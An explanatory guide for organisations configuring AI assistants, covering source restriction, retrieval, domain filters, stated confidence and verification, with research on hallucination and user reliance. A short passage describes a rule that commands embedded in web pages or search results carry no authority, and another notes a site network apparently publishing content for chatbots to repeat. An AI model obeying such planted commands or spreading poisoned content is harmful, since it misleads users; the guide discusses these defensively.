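# Configuring AI assistants for more reliable answers: restricted sources, stated confidence and reminders to verify

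## What can be set by default, and what counts as success

AI assistants are programs that answer questions in ordinary language using a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to produce similar text. Companies, hospitals, universities and government offices must configure these assistants before offering them to the people they serve. Three settings affect how far users can rely on the answers: which sources the assistant may use, whether it states how sure it is, and whether it reminds users to check its answers.

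Suppose a city council puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about housing benefit, parking permits and refuse collection. The council has turned down a resident's benefit claim, and she asks the assistant how long she has to appeal. The council's published rules give her one month.

Three parties influence the answer she gets: the developer, the company that trained the model; the operator, the organisation that deploys the assistant, in this case the council; and the user, in this case the resident. The operator influences the answer mostly through defaults, settings that apply unless someone changes them. Operators write many of these into the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The council's system prompt might limit the assistant to council services and have it give out the benefit office's phone number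 when it cannot help.

The model may answer the resident from what it learned in training, called trained-in knowledge. That knowledge probably covers benefit appeals in general, but it stops at the date when training ended and may never have included this council's rules. The alternative is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds the passages in a document collection that best match the resident's question and gives them to the model with the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages. Documents that the council has selected and vetted itself are called curated sources.

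With or without retrieval, the model can hallucinate. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle wrong answers from AI, defines a hallucination as plausible output that is unfaithful to the relevant source, policy, evidence or decision context. By that definition, an answer that is true elsewhere can still be a hallucination, as when the council's assistant gives the resident a neighbouring city's 60-day appeal limit instead of the council's own. She is unlikely to tell from the wording, because hallucinated answers can be as fluent and confident as correct ones.

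The council cannot easily deny responsibility for the mistake either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case that Blanchard and colleagues discuss, Air Canada argued that its chatbot was distinct from the company. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and found the airline liable for the misleading answer a passenger had received, although another page of its website had the correct information.

### Who may set what

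An operator configures a model that already has defaults, and some companies that make models publish the rules behind those defaults. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec and announced the latest edition on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, "developers" direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. OpenAI uses "developer" to mean a customer who builds on its models, so the council would be a developer in this sense, though the more general term is "operator". Most of the rules remain defaults that operators and users can change, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

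When instructions conflict, the one with higher authority takes precedence. An earlier edition of OpenAI's Model Spec set out five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with the old and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Can the operator override it? |
|---|---|---|
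| Root | The Model Spec only | No |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or its own messages to the model | No |
| Developer | The operator, plus some defaults in the Spec | Yes, explicitly |
| User | The user, plus some defaults in the Spec | Yes, explicitly |
| Guideline | The Spec | Yes, explicitly or by implication |

The names can be confusing because OpenAI reserves "system" for its own messages and puts the operator's standing instructions, which most people call the system prompt, at the developer level.

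When the operator and the user disagree, the operator's instruction prevails. If the council limits its assistant to council documents, a resident cannot lift the limit by asking, at least if the model behaves as intended. Text returned by a search tool ranks below all five levels and has no authority by default, so if a web page contains a command to the assistant, the model should treat it as information and not obey it.

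In the 2025 edition, OpenAI addresses uncertainty in a guideline, the weakest kind of rule. The model should hedge in conversational language ("I think", "I'm not sure", "if my sources are correct") and avoid percentages unless the operator or the user asks for them. A council that wants a number beside each answer would therefore have to request one. Generally, the model should mention uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does, and state it more plainly as the doubt grows or a mistake becomes more serious. A mistake about an appeal deadline is serious, for example, because a resident who misses the deadline may lose her claim.

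OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant should hedge or abstain (decline to answer) when the answer is doubtful. Hedging is better if the answer turns out right and worse if it turns out wrong, so the choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how bad each outcome would be. OpenAI didn't specify how much worse each outcome is than the one before it, and the council has to decide that for its own services.

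An implied instruction can override a guideline, so an operator can switch one off without meaning to. A system prompt that asks for short, definite replies might well remove the hedges, although nobody at the council decided to hide uncertainty from residents. The rule against lying, which also covers being forthright about confidence, was stronger in the 2025 edition because it was set at the user level, where only an explicit instruction could override it.

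The 2026 edition of OpenAI's Spec lists honesty and transparency as one of five core values, and Newsroom America reports that this includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style guidance in that edition. An operator who needs hedges or percentages in an exact form is better off specifying it in the system prompt than relying on a developer's wording to stay the same. The operator still has to test the result, since OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

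Other developers start from different documents. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. Constantin notes that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026. An operator who changes supplier may therefore find that the new model hedges differently under the same system prompt.

Users could undo some of what the operator has set, but research on defaults outside AI suggests that many will not. Johnson and Goldstein, in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When donation was the preset answer, 82% ended up as donors, compared with 42% when they had to opt in. In 2019, Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults and found a considerable average effect that varied widely between contexts. These studies concern choices such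 as organ donation and don't measure how often people change an AI assistant's settings. None of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate measured whether people changed a setting either. This may not matter for a service like the council's, since a resident typing into a box on a website usually has no settings page.

### Where each default acts

Restricting the sources changes the answer. If the assistant retrieves the council's appeals page and keeps to it, the resident reads "one month" and never encounters the problem. Blanchard and colleagues call measures of this kind system-side responses, and include both RAG and human review of answers before the user sees them.

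Stated confidence and reminders to verify are user-side measures, meant to change what the user does with an answer, and they leave its accuracy more or less unchanged. An assistant that tells the resident "60 days, but I'm not certain" has still given her the wrong deadline. The hedge helps only if she reacts to it and the assistant hedges more on its wrong answers than on its right ones. A fixed notice that the assistant can make mistakes doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong, and the evidence that such notices change behaviour is weak and mixed.

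The two kinds of measure therefore need different tests. An operator can check a source restriction by asking the assistant a few hundred questions and marking the answers. This would not show whether a reminder works, because any effect it has is on the reader.

### From skepticism to reliance

Blanchard and colleagues divide what a user thinks and does after receiving an answer into steps that researchers often treat as one. Skepticism is recognising that the answer may be inaccurate or need checking. Verification is checking it against at least one other source, which a user can attempt without finding the error. Reliance is letting the answer affect a decision.

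Suppose the assistant has told the resident she has 60 days. She may doubt the answer because of something in it, such as a conflict with her refusal letter. Blanchard and colleagues call this output-based skepticism. Category-based skepticism is a response to the kind of content, so she may distrust any deadline the assistant gives because she knows AI assistants are prone to slips with numbers and policy provisions. If she has neither doubt, she will put the 60-day deadline in her diary without checking it. This is likely, because she came to the website to lodge an appeal. Research on deception cited in the review finds that people in cooperative conversation seldom question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them.

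If she becomes suspicious, she may check the council's website. The check succeeds if she finds the appeals page and sees "one month", but fails if she lands on the page for parking fines, where the limit is 60 days, and leaves reassured. Even after a successful check, she might still trust the assistant over a page she suspects is out of date. Some users skip the check, either rejecting the answer outright or acting on it despite knowing they should check.

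The aim is appropriate reliance, which means that users accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. An operator that tracks only overreliance can mistake a harmful change for an improvement. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 questions right and users accept every answer, including the 20 wrong ones. The operator then adds a reminder that makes users warier but no better at telling right answers from wrong, so they accept only 70% of each. Wrong answers accepted fall from 20 to 14, but users now also reject 24 right answers, and the number of answers they handle correctly drops from 80 to 62.

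Most of the available research cannot trace an effect back through these steps. All 18 studies in the review's table examine reliance. Six also examine verification, two also examine skepticism, and the other ten examine reliance alone. Yet the interventions mostly target skepticism or verification. When people follow a labeled answer less often, the researchers tend to infer that the label made them suspicious or prompted them to check, but they rarely observed either. An operator who reads that a notice "reduced reliance" therefore does not learn whether anyone checked the answer.

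In an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues that the review covers, people choosing cars reported a more satisfying experience with an AI search tool even when their decisions were less accurate. Blanchard and colleagues therefore consider satisfaction and self-reported confidence inadequate measures of appropriate reliance. They suggest looking at traces of behaviour, such as whether users consult a source or revise an answer. They also note that direct studies of assistants deployed by real organisations remain rare. Much of what is known comes from quizzes, simulated advice and similar tasks, so operators have to make some allowance for that.

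### Accurate models, inaccurate users

The best evidence that even a good model doesn't make these worries unnecessary comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in written scenarios, such as having a sudden and very severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet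 search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

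Bean and colleagues found that the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave incomplete information, and users added more later in only seven of those. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one assistant correctly advised seeking emergency care, and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

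More was lost between the models' suggestions and the users' decisions. The figures indicate that close to half or more of the conversations in which a relevant condition came up ended without one in the user's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so users chose only slightly better than the mix they were offered. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Users were both accepting wrong suggestions and missing right ones, and a model that scored higher when tested alone would not by itself fix either problem.

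The researchers included Command R+ because it searches the open internet before it answers, but its users named no more relevant conditions than users of the other two models. This result comes from one model searching the whole web, so it is weak evidence of how a vetted collection would perform.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and today's models are far more capable. A current model might ask better questions and so draw out the missing symptoms. The researchers describe their results as a lower bound on performance, but consider it unclear whether better models will improve results with real users or only widen the gap. They could not have found this gap without recruiting people. When they replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, and their scores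 across scenarios were unrelated to the human participants' scores.

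## Choose the sources the assistant may use

In Bean and colleagues' experiment, Command R+ was the only model that searched the internet before answering, and it could use any website it found. An operator can set narrower limits by having the assistant work from a closed collection of documents, search only approved websites, search the whole web except certain sites, or try curated sources first and turn to the web when those lack an answer. Narrower limits generally give the assistant better sources but leave more questions unanswered.

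### What each option costs

With a closed collection, the council would load its own rules, forms and guidance into a database, and the assistant would retrieve only from it. This takes little work if the text already exists. For *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025) built a cancer chatbot by converting the website of Japan's Cancer Information Service to text and storing it in a searchable database. Writing a collection from scratch takes far longer. Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union, has an archive of 742 articles that 87 contributors wrote between 2011 and 2013, according to *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026). Keeping a collection up to date can take just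 as much work. The US Department of Labor compiles a yearly comparison of state unemployment insurance laws, which takes a team of attorneys more than six months, according to *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026).

A list of approved websites relies on a domain filter, a search tool setting that limits results to listed websites or excludes listed ones. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, needed only two web addresses to confine a commercial search assistant to the sites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. The site owners update the pages, so the operator maintains a list instead of a library of documents. But the operator also gives up control of the text, and the owners can move a page, let it go out of date or start publishing opinion pieces without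 notice.

Excluding sites from an otherwise open search takes the least work at the start, but the list is never complete. Einarsson and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which leading chatbots repeated claims from a Kremlin-linked network of sites in a third of tests. The network publishes millions of articles a year, apparently for machines to read. An operator that relies on exclusions has to keep finding the new addresses of such sites.

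Searching curated sources first and then the web costs as much as the two combined. The operator also needs a rule for when to switch and a label showing which kind of source each answer uses. Einarsson and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which web searches can also return the service's own vetted articles. They expect it to be cheap but have not tested it.

### The Evrópuvefur review

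Einarsson and colleagues compared a closed collection with open web search while preparing to relaunch Evrópuvefur in 2026. The service had been mostly inactive since Iceland's talks on joining the EU stalled in 2013, and the country was to vote on 29 August on whether to resume them. The researchers had a language model write 287 questions from material on the public debate, such as parliamentary speeches and media reports. Google's Gemini models then answered every question twice, once from about 670 of the service's archived articles and once from the open web.

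Five reviewers, all social science students with a background in European affairs, examined 449 of the 574 answers between May and early July. Some answers went to more than one reviewer, so there were 551 evaluations in total. The reviewers marked each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria and separately flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

The assistant answered the question in 91.5% of evaluations when it used web search, but in only 48.5% when it used the curated collection. The collection ended in 2013, and when it held too little on a question, the assistant usually said so. Such answers tend to fail on other criteria too, because they contain little to publish. The researchers therefore also counted only the evaluations in which the answer had addressed the question, and web search no longer led.

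| Share of evaluations that passed | Collection, all | Web, all | Collection, answered only | Web, answered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 48.5% | 91.5% | – | – |
| Factually accurate | 71.0% | 80.7% | 89% | 85% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 85.4% | 78.9% | 92% | 81% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 52.4% | 67.3% | 87% | 72% |

The difference between 89% and 85% accuracy is not statistically significant. The two figures also cover different sets of questions, because the assistant answered fewer questions with the collection, and those may have been easier. Accurate answers to other questions also don't help a user whose question goes unanswered. Of the 179 questions that reviewers saw in both versions, the assistant answered 82 only with web search and 8 only with the collection.

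Web search provided this coverage but drew on weaker sources. Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 (35%) of the 187 web answers they examined. They called 87 of the flagged sources untrustworthy and 23 irrelevant. In written comments, they objected mostly to partisan outlets, opinion pieces, and second-hand reports where an original document existed. Web answers cited nearly six sources each, so reviewers flagged about one citation in ten. The model cited these sources even though the system prompt had asked it to prefer a list of reputable sites.

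Flags cannot show which good sources are missing. Across all 287 web answers, the assistant never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In separate runs with nearly the same set-up, it cited RÚV 50 times, so an operator cannot assume the mix of sources will stay the same after a small technical change.

The 35% can't be fairly compared with the rate for archived articles, which reviewers flagged in 16 of 262 answers (6%). Reviewers could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant, but they could flag an archived article only as outdated, because editors had already vetted it. They could also see whether a source came from the archive or the web, which may have influenced their judgment. Only 82 answers had more than one reviewer, and two reviewers independently flagged a source in just six of them. In most of the flagged answers, then, only one reviewer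 objected, and a colleague might have disagreed.

The collection's 48.5% has a different weakness, because it measures an archive that nobody had updated for thirteen years against a debate about current events. A council that loads its current rules should be able to answer a much larger share of residents' questions, but it can't learn how much larger from a test that uses questions invented by a language model.

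### Good prose from poor sources

At Evrópuvefur, web answers with a flagged source scored only slightly lower than the others on other measures of quality, so an ordinary quality check would not reliably catch them. They addressed the question in 90% of cases, compared with 93% for answers without flags, read well in 73% compared with 83%, and were free of hallucinations in 84% compared with 92%. None of these differences is statistically significant, but all favour the answers without flags, and a larger sample might have confirmed a modest gap.

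The likely reason is that the model writes all the prose itself. It can turn a campaigner's blog or a government report into equally clear paragraphs, and the search program picks pages by how well they match the question, which a blog can do as well as a report. Readers can therefore tell little about a source from an answer's fluency or relevance. Overall, the reviewers considered 47% of the flagged answers publishable with minor edits, compared with 81% of the rest, but they had looked at the sources. An operator whose staff read only the answers would probably miss much of the problem.

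Commercial assistants also sometimes cite poor sources. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested four assistants on 100 claims about subjects prone to misinformation and looked up credibility ratings for the websites the assistants cited. Sites with low ratings made up 0.7% of Perplexity's rated citations and 2.3% of GPT-4o's. Yet 14% of chats with GPT-4o and 15% of chats with GPT-5 cited at least one disinformation site, because these assistants cited an average of 14 and 20 sources per chat. Perplexity cited an average of six, and 3.5% of its chats included such a site. In GPT-5's slower "thinking" mode, low-rated sites fell from 2.2% to 0.4% of citations, so the newest models may do better.

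Ratings of whole websites miss differences within a site. The Evrópuvefur review flagged Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news portal, eight times. Every flag for untrustworthiness was on an opinion piece contributed by a member of the public. A filter that can only admit or exclude whole sites would have to let in these opinion pieces to keep Vísir's news reporting.

### Tests in medicine

Nishisako and colleagues tested three chatbots in Japanese. One used only the Cancer Information Service, one used the top results of a Google search, and one had no retrieval. They asked each chatbot 62 questions, half on subjects that the service's website covered and half on subjects it didn't. A clinician classified the answers, consulting a second clinician about doubtful cases. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was false, invented or liable to cause medical harm.

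With GPT-4 as the model, the chatbot that used the cancer website answered 22 of the 62 questions and hallucinated in none. The Google version answered 30 and hallucinated in 8 (27%). Without retrieval, the chatbot answered all 62 and hallucinated in 23 (37%). The Google version produced fewer hallucinations than the one without retrieval partly because it answered fewer questions. The tests date from 2024 and used models that are now well out of date, and the sample is small, but the gap between the vetted website and the other two versions is wide.

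The researchers deliberately chose half the questions so that the vetted website could not answer them. More worryingly, the GPT-4 version also failed to answer 9 of the 31 questions that the website covered. The version using the older GPT-3.5 answered 30 of those 31, though two of its answers contained hallucinations. The nine failures therefore came from the retrieval or the model, and adding pages to the website would not have fixed them.

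Masanneck and colleagues tested a list of approved sites more directly. They asked three versions of the search assistant Perplexity 130 questions from the American Academy of Neurology's guidelines, four times with the open web and four times with only the Academy's sites and journals. Two neurologists rated the answers without knowing which setting produced them. The restriction raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 78% for the basic version, and from 80% to 88% and 81% to 89% for the two stronger ones. The share of plainly wrong answers hardly changed in the stronger versions, so their gain came mostly from turning incomplete or slightly inaccurate answers into correct ones.

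The researchers knew that the approved sites contained the answers, because the sites and the questions came from the same organisation. An operator can rarely be sure of that. Masanneck and colleagues suggest in reply that reliable sources in general made the difference, because, they say, OpenEvidence, a medical assistant that searches a much broader body of literature, performed about as well. This is not very convincing, since OpenEvidence got 82% right, which is closer to what the stronger versions of Perplexity scored on the open web than to what they scored with the restriction. The experiment shows what a list can add when it fits the questions. How much a current model would gain is unclear, because the tests ran in March 2025 and the weakest models gained most.

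### Tests in law

Legal research tools search databases that professional publishers maintain, so they show how reliable authoritative sources can make an assistant. Some vendors once promised hallucination-free citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), which Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) later published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters with more than 200 questions (Stanford HAI, *AI on Trial*). The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4. These rates are now dated, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading them with caution because the researchers appear to have tested older versions of the products.

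Newer results are mixed. Afane and colleagues, also at Stanford, tested AI survey tools from the same two companies on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. Westlaw AI got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. A research tool that some of the team had helped develop scored 83%. Westlaw AI often cited real laws that did not settle the question, such as a rule on deducting child support when the question was about food stamp debts. Lexis+ AI missed most of the laws it should have found.

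In a broader test by the evaluation company Vals AI, three specialised legal tools and ChatGPT all scored about 80% for accuracy on 210 research questions, while lawyers scored 71%. The specialised tools scored higher than ChatGPT for citing authoritative sources, at 76% against 70%, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Access to a legal database seems to have improved citations more than accuracy. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part.

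A small, closed collection does not prevent errors either. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) examined eight systems that answered from the EU's data protection regulation or from Luxembourg's civil code. They counted answers with at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. The best system produced such answers to 8% of questions on the civil code and 20% on the regulation, and the worst systems to nearly half. Most of these answers contained only one faulty claim. The search program mattered as well as the model. GPT-5's rate on the civil code rose from 8% to 22% when the researchers gave it a different search program. Questions written from a citizen's point of view generally led to more hallucinations than those from a legal expert's, which is a concern for a council.

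### The case against restricting sources

Despite their findings about the open web, Einarsson and colleagues do not recommend an approved list of sources. Such a list gives editorial power to whoever maintains it, which they consider uncomfortable for a public body and hard to reconcile with open access to information. People also disagree about which sources are trustworthy. Evrópuvefur's own system prompt, for example, listed Icelandic industry associations as reputable but left out RÚV. It also listed the pro-EU organisation European Movement Ireland under news outlets, yet one of the reviewers flagged an article because Iceland's own European Movement had published it.

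One reply is that open search also involves selecting sources, but a search company and a model do the selecting, and the operator can neither predict nor explain their choices. When web answers in the Evrópuvefur test cited Icelandic news outlets covered by a national survey, 57% of those references were to outlets with right-leaning audiences, although the separate runs produced a politically balanced mix. Critics can at least dispute a published list. Einarsson and colleagues suggest gentler measures, such as showing readers where information comes from, having an independent body label sources, or letting users choose which sites to search. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested how these would affect users of such a service.

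The objection is stronger for some questions than for others. The council is the proper authority on its own appeal procedure, and nobody is unfairly excluded if the assistant ignores blogs about it. But if the assistant uses only council documents to answer whether the benefit rules are fair, the council is using it to argue its own case.

Restricting sources can also make answers one-sided, even when every source on the list is sound. A reviewer who checks sources one at a time will pass each one and miss that they all take the same view. Einarsson and colleagues propose judging the balance of the whole answer as a separate criterion, one their own review lacked.

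A more practical objection is that the permitted sources may have gaps or be out of date. A resident whose question goes unanswered may turn to a less reliable source. Some gaps are hard to foresee. The research tool in Afane and colleagues' test searched only statutes, so it missed rules that Utah, Oregon and Nevada had put in regulations or policy documents. Even the Department of Labor's compilation, used as the answer key, had omitted 135 provisions that the tool found. Official texts can also contain outdated rules. Michigan's code still includes a benefit formula that applies only to claims from before October 2000, and the tool presented it as an answer. Operators can reduce these problems by tracking unanswered questions and dating every document, but that takes staff time for as long as the service runs.

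### Drawing up and maintaining a source list

The steps below put these findings in working order. No study has tested the procedure as a whole.

1. **Collect real questions.** Take a few hundred from call logs, emails and the website's search box, and group them by subject. Questions that staff or a model make up may miss what people actually ask.

2. **Decide who has the authority to answer.** A genuine document can still be the wrong one. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal source supports a claim only if it fits the jurisdiction, the date and the status of the text, among other things. For each document, record the area it covers, the dates between which it applies, and whether it is a rule, a draft or a commentary.

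3. **Write the rule for admission before picking sites.** Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, compiled a list of 1,397 Japanese domains by admitting only those that some outside institution had vetted. They accepted addresses that the registry issues only to verified organisations, members of the newspaper publishers' association, companies on the stock exchange, and sites that Wikipedia pages on certain subjects had cited at least twice. They left out blogging platforms, where it is often unclear who answers for the content. Where a site mixes news and opinion, admit only the sections or pages that meet the rule, if the search tool allows it.

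4. **Choose how strict to be for each subject.** The council might use a closed collection for benefits and a list of approved sites for general advice on debt. Masanneck and colleagues suggest that a program could pick the list to suit each question, but they have not tried it.

5. **Test the list on the questions.** Count correct answers, because finding a page on an approved site is not enough. Niwa and colleagues found at least one candidate page for all but 2 of 1,913 claims, yet their annotators could not settle 29% of the claims. For every failure, find out whether the document was missing, the search overlooked it or the model misread it. Have two people mark some of the same answers and open the links. Evrópuvefur paid its reviewers about €10 per answer. Niwa and colleagues spent about $7.50 per claim, or roughly $85 for an answer of average length, so checking claim by claim makes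 most sense where a mistake would be costly.

6. **Give each source an owner and a review date.** When a rule changes, the owner replaces the old text on the same day or marks the period to which it still applies.

7. **Publish the list and the rule behind it.** Tell users how to propose or challenge a source, and keep a record of each change and the reason for it.

8. **Audit the citations regularly.** Look for weak sources that the assistant cites and for strong ones that it never does. Repeat the test whenever the model or search tool changes, and at fixed intervals in any case, because suppliers can update their products without notice.

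## Hold the assistant to those sources, including when they lack the answer

A source list has no effect until the operator makes the assistant keep to it. Otherwise, the search program may return pages from unlisted sites, or the model may answer from its training without using any page. Operators have four main ways to prevent this, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | What it controls | What still gets past it |
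|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the system prompt | What the model tries to do | Whatever the model includes despite the instruction |
| Domain filter | Which sites a search can return | Answers that the model writes without searching |
| Setting that turns off trained-in knowledge | Whether the assistant may answer without a source | Unsupported details in an answer that does have a source |
| Check of each claim against the retrieved text | Which claims reach the user | Errors in the source itself, and mistakes by the checker |

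### Instructions in the system prompt

The easiest measure is to write the rule into the system prompt. Evrópuvefur's prompt for web search listed just under 100 trusted sites and told the model to prefer them to blogs, opinion columns and unfamiliar outlets. Einarsson and colleagues measured the effect in a separate experiment in April 2026 by having the same Gemini model answer the 287 questions twice more, once with the full prompt and once without the section on choosing sources.

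With the list, 21% of the model's 1,183 citations went to listed sites, compared with 12% of 1,330 without it. That raised the number of listed citations per answer from about 0.6 to 0.9. The model cited Útvarp Saga, the outlet that Evrópuvefur's reviewers had flagged most often, ten times both with and without the list.

These figures probably understate how well an instruction can keep a model to listed sites. The prompt asked the model to prefer those sites but allowed other reputable ones when the list was not enough, so a citation to an unlisted site often complied with the prompt and may have been sound. The researchers did not test a prompt that told the model to use only the listed sites.

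Instructions seem to work much better when the model already has the documents. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, short reference texts and asked questions that the texts often covered only in part. When the system prompt only introduced the text as reference material, the models made unsupported claims about 71% and 90%, respectively, of the question parts that the text didn't cover. When Mohammadi added an instruction to answer only from the material and admit any gaps, the rates fell to 0% and 6%.

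Evrópuvefur's model had to find its own pages on the open web, where the listed sites may have had little on a given question, while Mohammadi's models only had to stay within a short text. A council can therefore expect an instruction to keep to its sources to work better with a closed collection than with web search.

### Domain filters

A domain filter works inside the search tool, so the model cannot bypass it. According to OpenAI's *Web search* documentation, an operator can list up to 100 allowed sites or up to 100 blocked ones, and the filter also covers their subdomains. Evrópuvefur's whole list would just fit within the 100-site limit. Anthropic's *Web search tool* accepts an allowed list or a blocked list, but not both in the same request. Entries can include part of the address after the site's name, so an operator could allow a newspaper's news section but not its opinion pages,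 if the two have separate addresses.

The filter limits only what a search returns, and the model normally decides whether to search. According to Anthropic, Claude searches when a question depends on current or changing information, including facts about particular organisations. It answers directly when the question draws on "stable knowledge", such as established facts. Claude will probably search if the resident asks how long this council gives her to appeal, but if she asks what counts as an overpayment of benefit, it may treat that as an established fact and answer from its training. The filter then has no effect, and the only visible sign may be a missing citation.

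An operator can ask for a search before every answer, and Anthropic confirms that the system prompt can make Claude search more readily, but the operator is then relying on an instruction again. OpenAI has search models that always search before they respond, but they run on a different programming interface, where OpenAI does not offer domain filtering.

The search is more dependable if the operator's own software runs it and passes the results to the model with each question, as in ordinary RAG. The software can also withhold any answer without a citation. OpenAI can return a list of every page the model consulted, often more than it cited, so the council can check afterwards whether a search took place and what it found.

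### Settings that turn off trained-in knowledge

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building assistants with little programming, has a separate setting for each way an assistant can draw on material outside the operator's chosen sources. In its newer mode, an operator can list up to 25 public websites as sources. If the "Web Search" setting is on, the assistant also searches every public site indexed by Bing and mixes those results with the ones from the listed sites. The "Use general knowledge" setting controls whether the assistant may answer from its training, and Microsoft tells operators to turn it off if they want answers only from their own sources.

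The council would have to turn off both Web Search and general knowledge. Its list of sites doesn't restrict the assistant while Web Search is on, and general knowledge lets the assistant answer questions that have nothing to do with the council.

Another option in the product, "Search only selected sources", has a misleading name. Wong (2025) asked about it on Microsoft's support forum in December 2025, in a post titled *Generative answers node “Search only selected sources” still uses unselected sources*. Wong had chosen the option for one step of an assistant's work, selected a single Excel file and left general knowledge off. The replies still drew on a SharePoint site (a shared store of documents) that Wong had attached to the whole assistant.

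A Microsoft moderator replied to Wong that the product was working as designed. The option affects which sources the assistant searches first, but every step can still use anything attached to the whole assistant. The moderator suggested removing the site, building separate assistants, or extracting the data and supplying it directly. A forum reply carries less weight than official documentation, and Microsoft may have changed the product since. Still, a council that wants its parking assistant to ignore the housing documents would be safer building two assistants.

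No setting can remove what a model learned in training, because the model relies on it to interpret the question and write a reply. A setting can at most stop the assistant from answering without a source. Even when an answer has a source, the model can still add details from its training, for instance to fill out a short passage.

An operator can test for leakage with a copy of the collection. Suppose the council changes the appeal period in the copy from one month to 23 days and asks the assistant about it. If the assistant answers "one month", it is using trained-in knowledge. The council can then delete the appeals page from the copy and ask again. The assistant should reply that the documents don't contain the answer.

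One run of each test is not enough. In early trials, Mohammadi used a setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. In one case, the model's answers received the same verdicts in nine of ten runs on one day, but six days later the model gave the opposite answer in all three runs.

### Checks of each claim against the retrieved text

The last measure is to check the finished answer before the user sees it. A second program, usually another language model, splits the answer into separate claims, compares each one with the retrieved passages, and removes or flags any claims that lack support. Unlike a domain filter, this can catch a single unsupported sentence in an answer that otherwise follows its source. The extra check makes every answer slower and more expensive.

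Models have needed such a check. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports results for FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark that tests whether long answers stay within a document supplied with the question. In December 2025, the best of 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 74.2%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 69.0%, although it had the highest score across the whole set of tests. GPT-5 scored 69.6% and the later GPT-5.1 only 50.0%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are out of date, but an upgrade that improves a model overall can evidently make it worse at staying within a document.

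Checkers also make mistakes, including false alarms. Mohammadi labelled 20 answers by hand and ran them through RAGAS, a tool that scores how many of an answer's statements the supplied text supports. RAGAS found unsupported statements in all 20, including five that Mohammadi had judged to have none. The statements it counted as unsupported included advice, sums worked out from figures in the text, and the sentence "I don't have that information". If the council blocked every answer with a less than perfect score, it would also block answers in which the assistant admits it lacks the information, as the council wants it to.

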